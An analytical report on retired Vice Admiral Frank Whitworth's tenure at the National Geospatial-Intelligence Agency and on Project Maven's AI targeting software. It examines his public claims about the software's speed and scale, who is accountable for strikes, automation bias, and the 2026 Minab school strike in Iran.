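# Frank Whitworth on Project Maven and AI in Geospatial Intelligence

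## Who is Frank Whitworth, and why did Project Maven move to his agency?

Frank "Trey" Whitworth, a retired US Navy vice admiral, directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) from June 2022 to November 2025. NGA produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) from imagery and mapping data. In January 2023, the agency took over most of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to apply commercial AI to military imagery. Maven's models mark objects in satellite and drone images for analysts and strike planners. The Pentagon rarely discusses the program, so Whitworth's speeches and interviews are among the fuller official accounts of it. He described what the software does for commanders, who is responsible for decisions made with its help, and how to check a model before anyone relies on it.

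### Targeting, warning and safety of navigation

Whitworth liked to sum up NGA's mission as targeting, warning and safety of navigation. He explained each in a public conversation in late 2024, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*.

Whitworth described targeting as a cycle that starts with a commander's objectives and guidance and moves on to target development, which includes finding things that the rules of engagement allow a force to attack. NGA tells the commander what is at a given location and how sure its analysts are. DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate Maven AI capabilities into workflows* (2023) quotes a saying of his, "all targeting is inherently geospatial". A strike is intended to have an effect at a particular place and time, so someone has to identify the place.

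Warning takes up most of the agency's time. Analysts learn what equipment and behavior are normal at a location, then look for departures from that. Whitworth met his team at 8:45 every morning, and the meeting always opened with the same graphic, showing what the agency knew and did not know about a possible escalation to nuclear weapons. Safety of navigation is the least known of the three tasks. NGA charts new obstacles near airfields and newly discovered seamounts, and it maintains the World Geodetic System 1984, the reference frame used for military maps and the positions phones display.

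About 16,000 people do this work, including about 9,000 in northern Virginia, 3,500 in St. Louis and 500 in Denver. Another 1,000 to 1,500 are embedded with the military services, joint task forces and combatant commands (the headquarters in charge of US operations in a region or function). They can help a commander without asking the director's permission.

NGA is both an intelligence agency and a combat support agency of the Defense Department, so its director has two superiors. Whitworth took guidance from the Director of National Intelligence, who delegated to him the job of setting GEOINT standards across the government. He also reported to the Secretary of Defense through the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, whose office had run Project Maven from the start.

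### A career in targeting, then a job in industry

President Joe Biden nominated Whitworth to lead the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in January 2022, when he was director of intelligence for the Joint Staff, the body of senior officers that advises the president and the defense secretary. As Strout (2022) reported in *President nominates new chief for National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency*, he had earlier been intelligence director for US Africa Command and for Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secretive raids.

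Whitworth ran relocatable targeting for Central Command during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and this job best explains his views. Relocatable targets, such as missile launchers on wheels, may move before an analyst can find them in an image and an aircraft can reach them. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that this was among the hardest things he had ever done, and that mobile targets remain just as hard. Someone with that experience has an obvious reason to want a machine that searches images quickly, and has reason to know how a search can go wrong.

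Whitworth left NGA on 5 November 2025, and Army Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp succeeded him. By May 2026 she was preparing what she called a blueprint for an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). After leaving, Whitworth led r4 Federal, which sells AI decision tools to defense and intelligence customers, and in March 2026 he became a strategic adviser to Satellogic, which sells satellite imagery. Satellogic's *Frank D. “Trey” Whitworth, Former Director of the NGA, Appointed as President* (2026) announced his promotion to president on 8 September. He now runs the company's internal operations and shapes its strategy for defense and intelligence products. Reuters reporter Joey Roulette wrote that Satellogic has 18 satellites and plans a new constellation to image the whole Earth daily, which it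 is marketing to militaries, intelligence agencies and other customers.

Whitworth has a commercial interest in the field he used to oversee. The Next Web's *Satellogic hires the former head of US spy-satellite intelligence as president* called NGA the most important customer in the market where he now sells, but added that such moves are legal and common. By Whitworth's account, another agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, buys the commercial images, and NGA buys analysis of them. NGA's needs shape both purchases. His current statements about the demand for satellite data also help his employer, whereas in office he spoke as a director representing his own program.

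### From Project Maven to NGA Maven

Project Maven began because, by 2017, drones over the Middle East were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, who later led the project and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled people staring at screens for 16 hours a day, getting distracted and missing things. In a demonstration quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he said the first aim was to have AI point them to what deserved a look. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran the original team. The deaths of US troops and the prospect of war with an AI-equipped China motivated him, according to the University of Oxford's *Project Maven* (2026), a notice for a talk by the journalist Katrina Manson on her book about the program. The initial budget was $70 million, small by Pentagon standards,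 according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*.

Google, an early contractor, supplied image-recognition technology for the drone footage. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for warfare. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. This did not satisfy the protesters, because the review might lead to a strike. That June, Google decided not to renew the contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, the interface where users see what the models have detected and work through the steps of targeting.

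The move to NGA was under way before Whitworth arrived. His predecessor, Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, announced it in April 2022. According to Defense One's *NGA Will Take Over Pentagon’s Flagship AI Program* (2022), Sharp said the agency would receive Maven's GEOINT services, along with responsibility for labeled data, algorithms, testing and evaluation. Mark Munsell, then NGA's chief technology officer, expected the transition to take the next fiscal year.

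Other parts of the project were supposed to move to the Pentagon's new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), but that move was delayed. Congress had not passed a full budget for 2023, and the stopgap law funding the government barred spending on new transfers of this kind. Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy chief, blamed the delay on that law alone, according to *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022).

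NGA took over its share of Project Maven in January 2023, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov. Whitworth described the split that December in a speech to a defense technology conference, *Remarks as delivered by NGA Director Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth* (2023). His agency had "most of" the old project, namely the GEOINT lines of effort, which it had renamed NGA Maven. The CDAO got work outside those lines, and some duties stayed with the under secretary's office. Public descriptions of the CDAO's portion are vague. The CDAO's larger task was a plan to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services, which Maven's software and cloud infrastructure also supported.

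In the same speech, Whitworth announced that NGA Maven had become a program of record the month before, in November 2023. A program of record has formal requirements and its own line in the defense budget, while funding for an experiment has to be found each year. NGA made the change in under a year. The program also went through the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews what the military says it needs.

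Whitworth presented Maven's program-of-record status as the answer to his own earlier doubts. In August 2024 he told reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2024) that when the Maven team first briefed him as director, he asked hard questions, mainly about stewardship and return on investment. He knew that a program of record would have to justify its cost, and he later said that the new status helped the agency avoid paying for the same thing twice. His questions were reasonable, but he did not report the answers. Program-of-record status shows that a program has passed the department's reviews, but not that it was worth the money. Ten days after that session, the inspectors general of the Defense Department and NGA announced an inquiry into how effectively the agency had integrated Maven, in DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*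 (2024).

Part of the 2023 arrangement has since been reversed. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record in its own right by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the memo moves the system's administration and oversight from NGA to the CDAO. The CDAO had 30 days to take over oversight, and the Army was to handle future contracts with Palantir, according to the Reuters account in The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Pentagon officials now do most of the public speaking about the system, which had more than 100,000 users by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In November the CDAO was renamed the Super Intelligence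 Office, according to Newsroom America.

The order concerns the interface. Manson took this to mean that NGA's own Maven would in theory continue unchanged, though she planned to check. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026), Bredenkamp told Congress that her analysts use computer vision from the Maven program to detect objects automatically. Whitworth did not always distinguish NGA's Maven from the interface. He once called NGA "the overall engine" and the Maven Smart System its graphical interface. But when an interviewer asked whether Maven was the AI product, he answered that it was a graphical user interface and a decision process. A claim about "Maven" may therefore concern the models, the interface or the whole chain of work around them.

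### Why NGA?

Whitworth said the idea was to tackle the hardest problem first. NGA had the most data, so it would be the most difficult test for computer vision, and handling that much data required an agency with enough servers and network capacity. NGA could also supply what he called cross-domain solutions, systems that pass data between networks at different levels of secrecy. These matter because an intelligence model is of little use to a pilot or a planner if its output cannot leave the network where it runs.

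This explanation is partly a reconstruction, because the choice belonged to the under secretary, not Whitworth. Whitworth told the reporters in 2024 that the weight of the data was why he thought "they" had found NGA a sensible home. In 2022, Munsell had given a simpler reason, which was that his agency was keen to use five years of Pentagon investment. Whitworth also admitted a gap in NGA's infrastructure in the 2024 session. The networks were up to the job, but the computing power for running models was "still stuck in kind of 2016, 2017", and it slowed down as the number of models and detections grew. NGA's data is a stronger argument for the move than its infrastructure, because the agency already held the images and employed people who had studied them for decades, so it could teach models things that a separate project office could not.

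### Finding 20 pixels in 100 million

Computer vision is software that finds and classifies objects in images. An image is stored as a grid of pixels, each with numbers for its brightness or color. A model is a long calculation that turns those numbers into an answer, such as the label "aircraft", a location and a level of confidence. Its developers start with images in which people have marked the objects, which is called data labeling. They run the calculation, compare its answers with the human marks, adjust its internal settings to reduce the error, and repeat this a great many times. Then they run the trained model on new images, a step called inference. Each object the model marks is a detection, which an analyst can confirm or reject, and the corrections can be used in the next round of training.

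Airports use the same technology when a camera compares a traveler's face with a stored photograph. Whitworth repeatedly used this example to explain why his agency's task is harder. He said a face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view, whereas many of the objects his analysts look for fill "two one hundred thousandths of a percent". NGA's subjects are also often moving and trying to hide, while a traveler stands still and wants the machine to succeed.

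Two one-hundred-thousandths of a percent is 0.00002 percent, or one part in five million. In a 10,000-by-10,000 image, which has 100 million pixels, that is about 20 pixels, a patch roughly four pixels by five. A face filling the same share of this image as it does at the airport would cover 80 million pixels, four million times as many.

A small target also creates more chances for error. That image contains five million patches of 20 pixels. If, for illustration, a model judged each patch separately and raised a false alarm on only one empty patch in a million, it would still produce about five false alarms per image, perhaps alongside a single real target. Across thousands of images a day, analysts would have thousands of false alarms to review.

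The comparison is imperfect because an object's share of the view shows how much there is to search, but is a weaker measure of how clearly the object appears once found. In a billion-pixel image, the same fraction would be 200 pixels, enough for a much better look at a vehicle. NGA's models must also detect whether anything is there, whereas the airport camera mostly has to check whether two faces match.

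The number is also inexact. Whitworth said in his 2023 speech that he had added "a little bit of fuzz" to avoid revealing the resolution of US satellites, and he asked his audience not to reverse-engineer it. He had given a different figure on a podcast the week before, which he blamed on the number of zeroes. The 20 pixels give a sense of the scale of the search but aren't a reliable measure of satellite resolution.

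## What did Whitworth say Maven achieved, and do the figures hold up?

Whitworth gave many of his figures for Maven at the GEOINT Symposium, an annual conference for intelligence agencies and the companies that sell to them, where he gave keynotes in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Most of the figures are about volume and speed. He said very little about how often the models are right, which matters more to anyone planning a strike.

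### The three keynotes

In 2023, NGA had been running its share of Maven for only a few months. According to the prepared text that NGA (2023) published, the agency had already made targets clearer and located them more accurately. It had also refined its testing and made sure that Maven's models could run on other machine-learning platforms. Whitworth put no number on these gains, but he said that NGA was taking in about 1.5 million computer-vision detections a day from several providers and had begun bringing more than 18 million detections from Maven into its workflow. Analysts could now accept or reject detections on their own screens.

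The 1.5 million is a daily rate, while the 18 million seems to be a running total with no stated period. Neither number measures success, because a false alarm also counts as a detection. People could not have checked all the detections closely. Checking 1.5 million at ten seconds each would keep about 520 people busy for an eight-hour day. NGA's analysts had recorded about 5 million structured observations (findings in a standard, searchable format) over the past year, or roughly one for every hundred detections at that daily rate.

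The 2024 keynote was mostly about plans. USGIF's *GEOINT 2024 Keynote* (2024), a report by the industry foundation that runs the symposium, lists five goals: high-quality computer vision, AI in analysts' everyday work, AI in the tasking of satellites, an efficient shared infrastructure, and a leading position on ethical AI. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency wanted a tasking service that would continuously suggest options to the people who decide where to point satellites. Speed was a theme of the speech, but the foundation's report contains no measurements of it.

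Whitworth named 2025 the "Year of NGA - AI". In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024, and that they reached it through more than 35 tools belonging to the services and combatant commands. He said that latency, the delay in running a model on new data, had improved by 80 percent in a year. He also said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes in a recent exercise, and that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, had matched or beaten a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

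### One screen for intelligence, operations and logistics

The claims about staffing and targeting time depend on the Maven Smart System as well as the models. Military headquarters used to keep intelligence, plans and supply data in separate systems, so staff officers read from one screen and typed into another, which they called "swivel chair integration". Rear Admiral Liam Hulin of Central Command described it at a Georgetown University conference in August 2024, which Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024) covered. Retyping was slow and could introduce errors. With the new system, a person or sensor enters a fact once and other users can see it. Central Command was drawing on 179 live data feeds.

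The Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how it works. Images arrive from military and commercial satellites, a model highlights possible targets, and an intelligence analyst reviews them. The staff narrow the list to lawful targets, rank them and assign each to a unit that can fire on it. The request then goes up the chain of command for approval in the same software, where analysts can also store their damage assessment after the strike. The system also maps friendly forces, and it limits what each person sees by role and clearance, so allied officers can use it too.

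A planner choosing between two units needs logistics data to know which one has missiles left. Whitworth told reporters in 2024 that logistics workflows were joining those for operations in the interface, and that its real power was combining operations with intelligence. But in September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department was good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, Harper reported.

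Whitworth was guarded about real operations. When a reporter at the 2024 Defense Writers Group session asked for an example from the field, he said that European Command, Central Command and Indo-Pacific Command were using Maven. He would discuss exercises but not particular places, and he thought people were saying enough without his confirmation. He also refused to give the number of models or daily detections, though he thought Americans would be happy to hear the detection count. He had given a daily count the year before, and in 2025 he said only that NGA got "millions" a day, so outsiders can't follow the trend.

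According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, the United States used the system to send Ukraine "points of interest" on an industrial scale, with cloud-computing bills of $1 million a month. When reporters asked Whitworth in 2024 whether NGA's help to Ukraine went beyond commercial satellite images, he talked about the portal that supplies those images.

### Checking the figures

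| Claim | What it measures | Who supplied it | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million detections a day (2023) | Objects marked by models, rightly or wrongly | NGA | Daily intelligence work |
| 600 staff hours cut to 200 (2024) | Labor on one product | NGA | Monitoring of the war in Gaza |
| 20,000 active users (2025) | People using the software | NGA | Across the military |
| Latency improved by 80 percent (2025) | Speed of inference | NGA | Not stated |
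| Hours cut to minutes (2025) | Time from sensing to engagement | NGA, for an unnamed unit | One exercise |
| 20 people matched 2,000 (2025) | "Performance", undefined | NGA, probably following Probasco | Apparently exercises, compared with a war |

It isn't clear which software the 20,000 people were using. Whitworth told the symposium that they used NGA Maven, but Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, based on an interview with him, says that about 20,000 people used the Maven Smart System. His growth rates imply fewer than 10,000 active users in January 2025. Yet in August 2024, Central Command alone had about 13,000 Maven Smart System accounts, about 2,500 of them belonging to people who logged in at least a few times a week. If Whitworth was also counting Maven Smart System users, he must have left out dormant accounts, which makes his figure more credible, though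 he never defined "active".

Latency seems to have been the measure he valued most. He told The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, that the best way to judge a year was by how quickly the agency ran inference. An 80 percent cut in delay would shorten a ten-minute wait to two minutes, but if he meant that the models ran 80 percent faster, the wait would fall only to about five and a half. He gave no starting figure and didn't explain what caused the improvement. Nine months earlier he had complained that detections were slowing down for lack of computing power, and in the 2025 keynote he said NGA was the largest user of Nvidia's H100 AI chips in Amazon's classified cloud. New hardware may therefore explain much of the gain. The gain in speed doesn't show whether the models became more accurate.

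The drop from hours to minutes comes from one targeting cell in one exercise, and Whitworth named neither. Even when the units in Scarlet Dragon fire live rounds, they fire at practice targets. The size of the drop also depends on which steps are timed. The 18th Airborne Corps can complete a "target pass", one step in the process, in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET. Stanley has said commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with the detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Both claims make Whitworth's more plausible, but each covers only part of the time between sensing and engagement.

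His most convincing figure concerns Gaza. In August 2024 he told reporters that NGA was tracking the war's effects there each week, including damage to infrastructure and crops. One product that took about 600 staff hours at first now took about 200. The figure compares the same real task before and after, in an easily understood unit. But it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because Whitworth credited better databases and archiving along with computer vision, and analysts usually get faster at a task they repeat. He did not say whether the computer vision came from Maven.

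### Twenty people against two thousand

The comparison with the Iraq cell very probably comes from Probasco's study, which appeared nine months before the speech. Both texts describe the 2003 cell as a high point of efficiency in US military history, call the corps's result a "milestone", and then mention the Army's hope of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Whitworth didn't name Probasco. She wrote that the corps had shown it could match the earlier cell's performance, but he said it had matched and even exceeded it.

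Probasco gave no footnote for the comparison and no measure of performance, such as targets processed per day or the share correctly identified. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. So the comparison probably came from people who had helped build or use the system. She was writing about how they built it, and deliberately left out operational details.

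The two head counts may not cover the same kinds of people. The modern cell has 20 people, but Probasco wrote that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which may include everyone supporting it. The modern cell also has support, including people who label training images, engineers working beside the soldiers, and at least 21 software and AI companies. Counting them would shrink the 100-to-1 ratio by an unknown amount. The 2003 cell was also working in a real war, against an enemy trying to survive.

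Whitworth was in a good position to make the comparison, because he had run relocatable targeting for Central Command in that invasion. But he did not say what he was comparing. The public evidence doesn't support a saving of 99 percent, though the software plausibly lets a small staff do work that once took a much larger one, because it removes so much retyping and searching.

### How often are the models right?

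Maven's first model went to the Middle East in December 2017 to pick out objects in video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the combat trials, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. "Accuracy" could mean several things here. If a model finds 80 of the 100 trucks in a set of images but also marks 320 other things as trucks, it has found 80 percent of the trucks, but only 20 percent of its detections are correct. An analyst needs both numbers to judge how much the model misses and how far to trust what it marks.

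Performance also depends on the place. The review of Manson's book reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one model could take 10,000 accurately labeled images. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed similar problems when the weather changed. Probasco found that the soldiers worked with the developers on a fix, and that operators sometimes switched off models whose accuracy had dropped.

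These figures show why a single accuracy figure for "Maven" would mean little, but not how well NGA's models worked in 2025, since developers retrain them constantly. Better data exists, because the program hired MORSE Corporation to set up continuous testing. The government has a fair reason to keep some of the results secret, since an enemy who knew where the models failed would know where to hide. But this secrecy means the public has to rely on the agency's claims about accuracy, and Whitworth gave no accuracy rate in either his 2023 or 2025 keynote.

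### "Success begets challenges"

Whitworth was more open about the strain on his agency. Before Maven, a team of seven working seven days a week could get through about 15 percent of the drone video and threw away the rest, according to Bob Work, who launched the project as deputy defense secretary. Software removed that limit, but NGA's outdated computing power became a new one. At the Georgetown conference, Whitworth summed this up as "success begets challenges". The computing load grows quickly because running three times as many models over twice as many images takes six times as many runs.

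NGA was also short of people. Analysts already had to write structured observations, and now NGA wanted them to label images to train AI models. Whitworth said his workforce would have a problem if he asked for 15 percent of their day. The next day he told reporters that NGA planned to seek bids for more than $700 million of data labeling, which would let it pay others to do much of this work.

Computing power is still short. In the 2025 keynote, Whitworth said he expected more trouble as new satellites sent down more data, even if latency kept improving. In September 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing one of the department's biggest challenges. The department cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centers, so it has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones under a program called AI Arsenal.

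Probasco has blamed the computing gap on the Maven Smart System's lack of program-of-record status. She told DefenseScoop that this status would have prompted the services to plan for training and upkeep. That can't be the full explanation, because NGA Maven had held the status for nine months when Whitworth complained.

### Maven since November 2025

It is unclear who runs the Maven Smart System now that the Super Intelligence Office, formerly the CDAO, has taken it over from NGA. Reporters knew to ask Whitworth about it when NGA was in charge, though his answers had gaps. Army Colonel Molly Solsbury became program director in the summer of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). An anonymous source quoted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) said she had left the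 post by late November. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who held it, and the office's website now names only its top two officials.

Mazol said that about 50,000 people were using Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and he linked the increase to the war with Iran. If he was counting accounts, and if people log in as often as they did at Central Command in 2024, fewer than 20,000 would be regular users. The Marine Corps expanded its licenses on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and Poland signed a contract for the software in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that he was aiming for more than three million users across the department.

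The cost has risen too. Palantir's 2024 contract for the system had a ceiling of $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The budget request for fiscal 2027 included more than $1.5 billion to give more people access. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* gives a higher figure, which may cover more years or more of the program.

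The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, has been the largest publicly known test of Maven. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He told Congress that the question was now how to scale AI-enabled warfare, no longer whether it works.

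The strike counts are the best public evidence so far for Whitworth's claim that Maven speeds up targeting, because they come from a war instead of an exercise. But they depend on how many aircraft and munitions the United States had in range and how long its planners had to prepare. They don't show how many targets a model found first, or how many the planners had identified correctly. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's public demonstration of the software wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Faster targeting also worsens a problem the war exposed. Stanley said the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around the munitions it would have over the next 90 days.

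## Who is responsible when AI helps to choose a target?

At the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2024, an audience member asked Whitworth whether he held decisions involving AI to a different standard from decisions people make alone. He replied that a human, the commander, was still accountable. NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System helped people decide, but the software was "not a decision-maker". When the moderator asked whether contractors' AI had to follow the same rules as the government, Whitworth similarly said that an official decides whether to accept a product.

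This settles who is responsible for a strike, but the question was about standards. A commander also needs to know how thoroughly to check what the software shows before acting on it, and most criticism of Maven concerns that checking.

### From distinction to a decision

Whitworth's reasoning starts with the law of armed conflict. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. He told the Defense Writers Group that this was one of the hardest things in targeting, and that his agency invested more in it than in any other principle of the law. He gave out coins that read "NGA: Vanguard of Distinction".

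To obey the rule, a commander must know what is at the place under attack. This requires positive identification, which is a judgment, made with a stated level of confidence, that an object or person is what the analyst thinks it is. Whitworth said NGA made more of these judgments than just about any other US agency, and that a wrong one could lead to an apology on behalf of the nation. In his 2025 keynote, he said that ensuring positive identification was the prerogative of the president, the defense secretary and the officers to whom they delegate authority to attack. The person with that authority decides whether the analysts' advice is good enough.

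A model's "confidence" is narrower than an analyst's. If a model marks a truck with a score of 90 percent, the score reflects how closely the pixels resemble trucks in its training images, not who is driving or why. A model could correctly mark every truck on a road without helping anyone tell a disguised missile launcher from a delivery van. One questioner at the Council asked about launchers disguised as civilian vehicles, but Whitworth answered only the part about mobility.

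Whitworth, who had spent almost 36 years in targeting, told The Cipher Brief that he always wanted several overlapping sources to support an identification.

### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

Whitworth described most of the cycle at the Council. He said that AI "makes its money" in target discovery.

| Step | Part played by software in Whitworth's account |
|---|---|
| The commander sets objectives and guidance | None mentioned |
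| Staff search for possible targets | Models scan images and mark objects |
| Staff check that a target is valid under the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance | None mentioned |
| Analysts identify the target and state their confidence | Models supply detections, and the interface shows levels of confidence |
| Staff match the target to a munition and something to deliver it | The interface shows what is available |
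| The engagement authority decides | The interface presents the information |

The difference between helping and deciding is less clear than the table suggests. People can't approve or reject a target that the AI never shows them, and a ranked list draws their attention to the targets at the top.

The software's role has also grown. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cited senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven now included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create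 targets. In 2024, Whitworth had described adding text to computer vision as a future project.

### The reluctant revolution

In his 2023 keynote, which NGA published, Whitworth explained his objection to machines making these decisions. He borrowed the phrase "Revolution in Military Affairs", which strategists used in the 1990s to describe the effect of information technology on armed forces (Wirtz, 2025, *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*).

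Whitworth called the current revolution "reluctant". Weapons had become so fast, accurate and long-ranged that it was harder to justify putting Americans within their reach, so militaries were turning to remote weapons. Many soldiers disliked this because they felt honor-bound to be at the front with their teammates. Adversaries did not feel this obligation, he said, and would eventually push the United States and its allies to follow them.

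He then warned of a "Devolution", which he defined as "an unmanning of decision-making in the application of force against unwitting actors". A machine could replace the pilot but should not replace the person who decides to attack. In a later academic piece, he named the revolution "Drones, Codes, and Spacecraft". In the 2025 keynote, he explained that the reluctance applied only to drones, since the military had already built two combatant commands and a service around codes and spacecraft.

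He didn't define "unwitting". It probably means people who don't know an attack is coming, which would explain why he treated defense differently. At the Council he said autonomy was not an American way of war for offensive operations but probably was for defensive ones, and that he deferred to his superiors. A missile heading for a ship leaves little time for discussion and has no one aboard.

Defensive systems can still misidentify what they shoot at. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries operating largely in automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

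Whitworth's view of offensive autonomy was also stricter than the policy he worked under. The Defense Department's 2023 directive did not ban autonomous weapons for offense, but it required that people be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. It also exempted some defensive systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons needed.

Whitworth's account of the revolution suggests that less reluctant enemies can push the United States into using remote weapons. If so, they can also push it to let machines decide, because waiting for a person takes time, and Whitworth gave no reason to expect the pressure to affect only the choice of weapons.

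### Seventy-two seconds per decision

The pressure for speed also comes from the US Army. Whitworth said in 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". If a targeting cell of 20 people, the size he praised in the same speech, shared this work equally, each person would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If an image analyst, a lawyer and an officer from the cell each had to look at every target, the average look would last 24 seconds. A single commander who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

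Critics of fast targeting argue that approval at this pace is a formality. They say the person who clicks can be held legally responsible, but nobody has really judged the target.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence, or to overlook what the computer doesn't flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Volunteers did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. The experiment is a good reason not to count a human's approval as an independent check, though it can't supply an error rate for Maven because the volunteers weren't targeting officers.

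Whitworth relied on experienced analysts to catch a model's mistakes. He told reporters in 2024 that clever adversaries would try to confuse the models, and that he trusted analysts with 10 to 40 years in the job to notice. This safeguard is sensible if those analysts see the image and have time to study it.

The best reply to the objection is that Whitworth counts dismissals as decisions. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 decisions are easy dismissals that take 20 seconds each. They would take five of the cell's 20 working hours, leaving nine minutes for each of the 100 possible strikes, which is enough to look at a second source. But a single commander approving all 100 strikes would still have only 36 seconds for each.

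Software may also make each decision more accurate, since it doesn't get tired or bored. But the number of mistakes depends on the number of decisions too. If software halves the error rate and lets a staff strike ten times as many targets, the staff will make five times as many mistakes.

### The school in Minab

The most serious publicly known case involving Maven came almost four months after Whitworth left NGA. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, next to a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Other counts are higher, including 175 or more dead in the Asser Institute's *Three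 questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

There is broad agreement that the target data was out of date. The building had once been part of the base. According to the legal analysis site Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that listing to set the coordinates without checking it against current images.

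An analyst had noticed the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarized. But the analyst recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, so commanders never saw it. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. An image from about 2019 should have shown the fence and the entrances, so the images' age can't fully explain the mistake. It seems nobody used the images to question the label.

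The role of AI is in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that people were to blame for the error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Former military officials also blamed people in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and pointed to outdated data that people had maintained and fed into Maven. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list, though Central Command would not comment on AI's role. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school.

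In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators assigned AI part of the blame. Its sources were officials involved in an unreleased internal review. According to Erfan's summary, they listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. His headline goes further, saying that the Pentagon blames AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) is more careful and says that AI-assisted targeting contributed. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet Focus, names the system as Maven.

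The March and September accounts can both be true. People left the wrong label in the database, and software then helped other people act on it quickly. Semafor notes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. When planning took longer, people had more chance to notice an old label.

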